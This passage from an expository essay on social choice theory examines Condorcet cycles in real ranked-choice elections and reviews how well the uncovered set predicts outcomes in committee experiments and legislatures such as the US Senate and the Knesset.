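| Arab beats Gordon | 4,324 to 4,099 | 225 |
| Gordon beats Worlobah | 3,708 to 3,635 | 73 |
| Worlobah beats Arab | 4,056 to 4,037 | 19 |

Todd and Volić find the same first two margins, but their third is 15 votes. In their count, each of the three candidates in the cycle also beats Anderson and Gaskin by at least 2,017 votes, and Anderson beats Gaskin by 2,740. The complete majority graph therefore has three blocks: the cycle, then Anderson, then Gaskin.

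The top cycle and the uncovered set both consist of Arab, Gordon and Worlobah, and no neutral majoritarian rule can distinguish between the three candidates. The city used instant runoff voting, which eliminated Gordon, who had the fewest first-place votes of the three, and elected Worlobah over Arab.

The sizes of the majorities do not determine a winner either, because the result depends on how we measure them. If we drop the victory with the smallest margin, Worlobah's over Arab, then Arab wins. If we measure a victory by the number of votes on the winning side, the smallest is Gordon's over Worlobah, with 3,708, and dropping it makes Worlobah the winner. The same ambiguity occurs in the Govan ward of Glasgow. Todd and Volić list Worlobah as the winner under ranked pairs, Schulze's rule and the rule that elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. These results agree with the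 second measure.

The two measures can disagree only because many ballots are incomplete. About a third of these voters ranked just one of the three, and their missing preferences could have removed the cycle. If the 822 voters who ranked only Gordon had favored Arab over Worlobah by at least 20 votes, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. If the 1,572 who ranked only Arab had favored Worlobah over Gordon by at least 74, Worlobah would have been the Condorcet winner. If the 492 who ranked only Worlobah had favored Gordon over Arab by at least 226, Gordon would have been. Some of these voters may have had preferences they couldn't record, since Minneapolis lets people rank only three candidates and there were five.

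The other American cycle occurred in a 2022 school board election in Oakland with only three candidates. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Officials first named Resnick the winner, then found an error in the count and declared Hutchinson elected.

### Why the models and the records disagree

Impartial culture assumes that the population is perfectly balanced on every pair of candidates. The margin between two candidates then comes from chance alone and is typically about √n votes among n voters, or 1,000 votes among a million. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, call the model a "worst-case" environment for this reason. Real elections are rarely so close. In Minneapolis, 8,915 voters ranked at least one of the three leading candidates, which gives a √n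 of about 94. The candidates in the cycle were about as close as the model assumes, with margins of 19, 73 and 225, but the seven other margins were all above 2,000.

The size of the electorate matters a great deal once the population leans even slightly one way. Suppose each voter prefers A to B with probability 51%. Among 33 voters, A's expected lead is less than one vote, while chance typically moves the margin by about six, so B wins nearly half the time. Among 70,000 voters, the expected lead is 1,400 and chance typically moves the margin by only about 265, so A almost always wins. A large electorate therefore tends to have the same majorities as the population it comes from. It will have a cycle if the population does, or if several pairs are very close. Judging by the records, both are rare in public elections. In a small poll, chance can produce a cycle or a tie even if the population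 has a clear ranking, which probably explains part of the gap between the online polls and the public elections.

Single-peaked ballots would prevent cycles, but the condition is too demanding to be the main reason cycles are avoided. Only 1.3% of Boehmer and Schaar's elections are single-peaked, and nearly all of those are based on boxing rankings. In about half of the elections, more than 20 of the 30 votes would have to be removed to make the rest single-peaked. Boehmer and Schaar also cite a study of two large sets of ballots from the 2002 Irish general election, where more than 95% of the voters would have to be removed. Since 86% of Boehmer and Schaar's elections still have a strict Condorcet winner, much looser agreement must usually be enough.

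Incomplete ballots also affect how many cycles appear in the records. If every voter ranked only one candidate, x would beat y exactly when x had more first places, and there could be no cycles. McCune and Wilson take 35% as the typical share of such ballots in American ranked elections. Complete rankings might therefore contain some cycles that the published ballots do not, although the Minneapolis ballots show that completing them can also remove a cycle. Boehmer and Schaar's 6% comes from complete rankings, so it does not have this problem, but most of those rankings do not express political opinions.

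Finally, none of these collections is a random sample of collective decisions. Researchers can count pairwise majorities only where people rank the candidates and somebody releases the ballots. In the United States, a limited number of cities and states meet both conditions, and the two American collections overlap, so they are not independent evidence. In some places a primary has already narrowed the field. Most of the Scottish elections fill three or four seats, and McCune and Wilson note that parties often run several candidates in such contests, which makes the ballots look different from those in single-winner elections. The online polls come from people who chose to use that website. Committees that choose among several versions of a bill are mostly missing from these collections.

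### How selective the uncovered set is in practice

Nearly all recorded public elections have a Condorcet winner, and in those elections the uncovered set contains only that winner, although theorems show that in a random tournament the probability that it contains every alternative approaches one as the number of alternatives grows.

When there is no Condorcet winner, the uncovered set usually can't narrow the choice further than the top cycle does. Seedig reports that the top cycle very rarely has more than three members in real data. In a typical case, the 2022 council election in West Garioch, Aberdeenshire, three of the eight candidates formed a cycle and each of them beat the other five. With a top cycle of three, the uncovered set, the Banks set, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set all return the same three winners. The uncovered set can be smaller than the top cycle only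 if the top cycle has at least four members, as in the running example. The differences among these rules would therefore rarely have changed the result of a public election.

The choice between a majoritarian rule and instant runoff matters a little more often. If voters had submitted the same ballots, the two rules would have elected the same candidate in 179 of Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 elections. Choosing from the uncovered set would have elected Andy Montroll in the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, and Nick Begich in the August 2022 special election for Alaska's U.S. House seat. Both were Condorcet winners whom instant runoff eliminated. In Minneapolis, it would have produced a three-way tie instead of a win for Worlobah.

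Small groups with many options have more use for a theory of how to choose without a Condorcet winner, since about a quarter of the online polls had none. For these groups, the treatment of ties may matter as much as the treatment of cycles. In Boehmer and Schaar's data, ties left more elections without a strict winner than cycles did. A small group that adopts the uncovered set should therefore also decide in advance which definition of covering it will use.

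## Committee experiments and legislatures

Committees seldom publish their members' preferences, so researchers can rarely tell from the records which majority graph a committee faced. In a laboratory, experimenters can assign the preferences, compute the uncovered set and check whether the committee chooses from it. For real legislatures, researchers must first estimate the preferences from recorded votes.

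### Five people and a plane

Most laboratory studies follow a design from Fiorina and Plott's *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978). Five people choose a point in a plane. Each has an assigned ideal point and earns more money the nearer the final choice is to it. The committee starts from a point that nobody likes, near the edge of the plane. Members take turns proposing other points, and a proposal replaces the current point if a majority votes for it. Once a majority votes to stop, the current point is the outcome.

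McKelvey's theorems suggest that a committee using majority rule could end up almost anywhere unless some point is unbeaten. Theorists call the set of unbeaten points the core. Fiorina and Plott ran one series of experiments in which a member's ideal point was the core, and a second in which they moved that ideal point slightly so that there was no core. Outcomes clustered around the core in the first series and were only slightly more spread out in the second. Fiorina and Plott compared the results with 16 theories and rejected 12. The core predicted outcomes best when it existed, but none of the theories explained the clustering when there was no core. Results also differed considerably between high and low stakes, which is a reason to distrust experiments that pay people almost nothing.

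### Finding the set on a grid

The uncovered set was not among the 16 theories. Even after Miller proposed it in 1980, nobody could draw it for a five-person committee, because an exact description existed only for three voters. McKelvey pointed out in 1986 that the two-step principle gives a brute-force method for finding the set, and Bianco, Jeliazkov and Sened (2004) implemented that method in *The Uncovered Set and the Limits of Legislative Action*.

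Their program replaces the plane with a grid of points. For each point x and each y that beats x, it checks whether every point that beats y also beats x. If so, y covers x and the program deletes x. A grid of 100 by 100 has 10,000 points and up to 10¹² triples to check, so the program first roughly locates the set on a coarse grid and then repeats the search there on a finer one.

Bianco, Lynch and colleagues (2006) applied the method to old experiments in *A Theory Waiting to Be Discovered and Used*, whose title comes from Fiorina and Plott's speculation about their results. In Fiorina and Plott's series without a core, 12 of the 15 outcomes were in the uncovered set and another was just outside. Across nearly a dozen experiments, about 90% of outcomes were in the set. That percentage means little without the size of the set, because the uncovered set can include every Pareto-optimal policy,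 as Feld and colleagues showed for three voters.

### Experiments designed to test the set

*The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule* (Bianco, Lynch and colleagues, 2008) reports new experiments in which the uncovered set moved and changed size. In one, the members of five-person committees used computers and could send one another anonymous messages. Changing one member's ideal point between the two versions of this experiment shrank the uncovered set from 64% to 18% of the Pareto set, which is the polygon that the ideal points span. The other experiments used groups of 35, with pencil and paper and little or no communication. The members' ideal points formed two clusters, like parties, and moving a few members from one cluster to the other changed which cluster had the majority.

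*The uncovered set and its applications*, by Bianco, Kam and colleagues, gives the results of all 103 sessions. A near miss is an outcome within one grid unit of the uncovered set.

| Experiment | Sessions | In the Pareto set | In the uncovered set | Including near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people, large set | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Five people, small set | 28 | 26 | 17 | 21 |
| 35 people, first majority | 25 | 25 | 10 | 16 |
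| 35 people, second majority | 22 | 22 | 10 | 13 |

The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than the 17 hits in the second, because committees picking points at random from the Pareto set would have landed in the large set about 18 times out of 28 and in the small one only 5 times. The Pareto set contains nearly all the outcomes, but it excludes much less of the plane.

Overall, 63% of the outcomes were strictly inside the uncovered set, and 76% were inside it or within one grid unit of it. In the groups of 35, fewer than half were strictly inside. The 2008 paper's statement that outcomes "overwhelmingly" lie in or near the set therefore depends on the near misses, and the one-unit margin enlarges a small set proportionally more than a large one. Outcomes followed the set when the ideal points changed, which is better evidence that the set predicts them. Bianco and colleagues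 also found that outcomes inside the set were not necessarily stable, because majorities could still replace one uncovered point with another.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though. The uncovered set is usually in the middle of the plane, where people looking for a compromise would aim even if they knew nothing about covering.

### The strong point

Grofman and Godfrey (2014), in *Aspiration Models of Committee Decision Making*, describe a theory that predicts the old experiments about equally well. A point's win set is the set of points that beat it. The strong point has the smallest win set, which makes it the spatial counterpart of a Copeland winner. Few points beat a position near the strong point, so a committee that reaches one will probably stay there.

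Guillermo Owen and Lloyd Shapley showed in 1989 how to find the strong point. It is a weighted average of the ideal points, and a voter's weight is the share of median lines on which that voter is pivotal. For the earlier three voters at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the weights are proportional to the angles of the triangle, which makes them 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The strong point is therefore (0.25, 0.25), close to the yolk's center at about (0.29, 0.29). If W is the area of the strong point's win set, a point at distance d from the strong point has a win set of area

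W + πd².

Points with small win sets also account for about 90% of the outcomes in the old experiments. Both theories predict central outcomes, so they are hard to tell apart, especially if the yolk is small. Grofman and Godfrey add that neither explains how a committee that can propose any point in the plane reaches the predicted region. The theorem about sophisticated voting doesn't explain this either, because it assumes a finite agenda that the voters know in advance.

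In *Predicting majority rule*, Bower-Bir, Bianco and colleagues (2015) tried to distinguish between the two theories using data from eleven earlier experiments. They divided each plane into four quarters around the strong point. If only distance from the strong point mattered, each quarter should contain about 25% of the outcomes. Instead, quarters that held more of the uncovered set also held more of the outcomes, a relationship significant at the 1% level. They conclude that the strong point adds little predictive power beyond the uncovered set. This evidence is not decisive, because anything else that lies off-center in the same direction as the uncovered set would produce the same pattern.

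### Fairness

One possible explanation is that committees favor points that give everyone a similar payoff. Sauermann (2021) tested this in *Prosociality in Majority Decisions*, again with five-person committees. The experiment changed which points gave equal payoffs but kept the uncovered set fixed. The uncovered set depends only on the majority graph, which in turn depends only on how each member ranks the points. If one member's payoff falls faster with distance from their ideal point, their ranking stays the same, but the points at which all five members earn similar amounts move.

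The uncovered set contained 94% of the decisions when it also contained the fair points, and 4% when it did not. Sauermann concludes that concern for others, rather than strategic foresight, makes majority decisions predictable.

This is the most damaging laboratory result for the uncovered set as a prediction. In the set's defense, people who care about fairness may not have the preferences that the experimenter assigned, which would make the set computed from their payoffs the wrong one. But then nobody can predict the outcome from the payoffs without first measuring how much each member cares about fairness. It is also unclear how far the result applies to legislatures, where members cannot compare their gains in money.

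Experiments with a core are another hard test of the uncovered set, because with an odd number of voters it contains only the core point. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, Sauermann (2016) reused two of Fiorina and Plott's configurations but had each committee decide repeatedly. Outcomes moved away from the core over time. McKelvey and Ordeshook had already reported results about the core that they called "disconcerting" in *Experiments on the Core* (1981).

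Few studies have so far tested the uncovered set directly. Sauermann's 2021 experiment is among the most recent. Most of the favorable results come from one group of collaborators.

### From roll calls to positions

Researchers estimate legislators' ideal points from roll calls, which record how each member voted. The usual model represents each vote by two points, one for the policy if the motion passes and one for the policy if it fails. Members tend to vote for the nearer point, with some random error. Each vote divides the plane along the line halfway between its two points, and a member who votes yes is probably on the yes side. Many votes narrow down where each member stands relative to the others. A computer searches for the positions that best fit the recorded votes. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004) mention describing the divisions in a legislature and testing theories about how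 it works as the two main uses for these estimates.

Bills are harder to place than legislators because the yes point and the no point can both move the same distance away from the dividing line without changing it. Jeong (2008) used the agenda to help with this problem in *Testing the Predictions of the Multidimensional Spatial Voting Model*. When an amendment passes, the amended bill is one of the options in the next vote, so it must have the same position in both votes. This put senators and proposals on one scale and made possible the first test of the uncovered set on real roll calls.

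### Congress and the Knesset

Bianco, Jeliazkov and Sened wanted to know which policies a legislature such as Congress could enact. The answer matters for a long dispute among political scientists over whether majority-party leaders get their way by controlling the agenda or because their party has more votes. Settling it requires knowing what majority rule would produce without the leaders' help.

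Bianco and Sened (2005) used the uncovered set as a benchmark in *Uncovering Evidence of Conditional Party Government*. They found that when legislators are polarized, outcomes lean toward the majority party even if its leaders do nothing. The party can still gain more by controlling the agenda.

In *Closing the Deal*, Jeong, Miller and Sened (2009) studied four major civil rights acts in the Senate. Opponents offered amendments to split off pivotal members of the winning coalition. The final acts were some distance from that coalition's first choice but appeared to lie within the uncovered set.

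Bianco and colleagues describe the 1974 debate on federal aid to education, which had two dimensions, racial integration (including busing) and the scope of federal funding. The Democratic leadership's bill was liberal on both, but the estimated uncovered set was small and much more conservative on race. Successive amendments moved the bill into the set. The final version was outside the uncovered set for the Democrats alone, which counts against the view that the majority party dictated the result.

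Another alternative to the uncovered set was the supermajority core, the set of policies that no supermajority would replace. The two sets overlapped too much for the final bill to distinguish between them. Bianco and colleagues reject the core because it predicts few successful amendments, and the Senate amended the bill repeatedly. But the test is easier to pass than it looks, because the positions of the senators and of the bill come from the same votes. A version of the bill that keeps winning those votes will tend to appear near the middle of the senators, where the uncovered set usually is.

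Their other case is the Israeli parliament, the Knesset. Under a reform that took effect in 1996, Israelis cast one ballot for prime minister and another for a party. Bianco and colleagues located the voters with a survey and the parties with experts' answers to the same questions. The voters' uncovered set hardly changed between 1992 and 1996. The parliament's set was a single point in 1992, the position of the Labor Party, and was much larger in 1996 as small parties gained seats. Bianco and colleagues attribute this growth at least partly to the reform, which Israel later reversed. The comparison covers only two elections, and other things may also have affected the parties' seats and positions.

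### What the estimates assume

Roll-call studies usually assume that members prefer policies closer to their ideal points and that all members weigh the issues the same way. If all senators cared twice as much about race as about funding, stretching one axis would correct for it. But if some cared more about race and others more about funding, no single stretch would work, and the computed majorities could be wrong even if every ideal point were correct.

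Two dimensions may also be too few. *Legislator Ideal Points and the Spatial Voting Model* (2001) proves that estimates that ignore the agenda can find fewer dimensions than those that use it. The grid method works in higher dimensions, but adding a third axis increases the grid from 10,000 points to a million.

Small errors in the positions can greatly change the uncovered set. In the five-person experiments, moving a single ideal point was enough to shrink it sharply. *In Search of the Uncovered Set* (Miller 2006) examines a similar problem in the 2004 estimates, where small changes in the relative sizes of the parties appeared to move the set. The 1974 study shows this uncertainty by drawing the set as shaded contours instead of a single boundary.

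The Senate also has an even number of members, so ties can matter. Gary Cox claimed in 1987 that when the core is a single point, the uncovered set is that same point. Bhattacharya, Brosi and Ciardiello (2018) showed in *The Uncovered Set and the Core* that this can fail with an even number of voters. Cox's claim then holds only if the core point beats every other point, rather than tying with some of them.

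The most awkward assumption in the standard estimates is that every vote is sincere, because a main argument for expecting uncovered outcomes is that legislators look ahead. In the earlier example of sophisticated voting, voter 2 votes for a against d despite ranking d first. An analyst who took that vote as sincere would place voter 2 closer to a than to d, and would compute the uncovered set from the wrong preferences.
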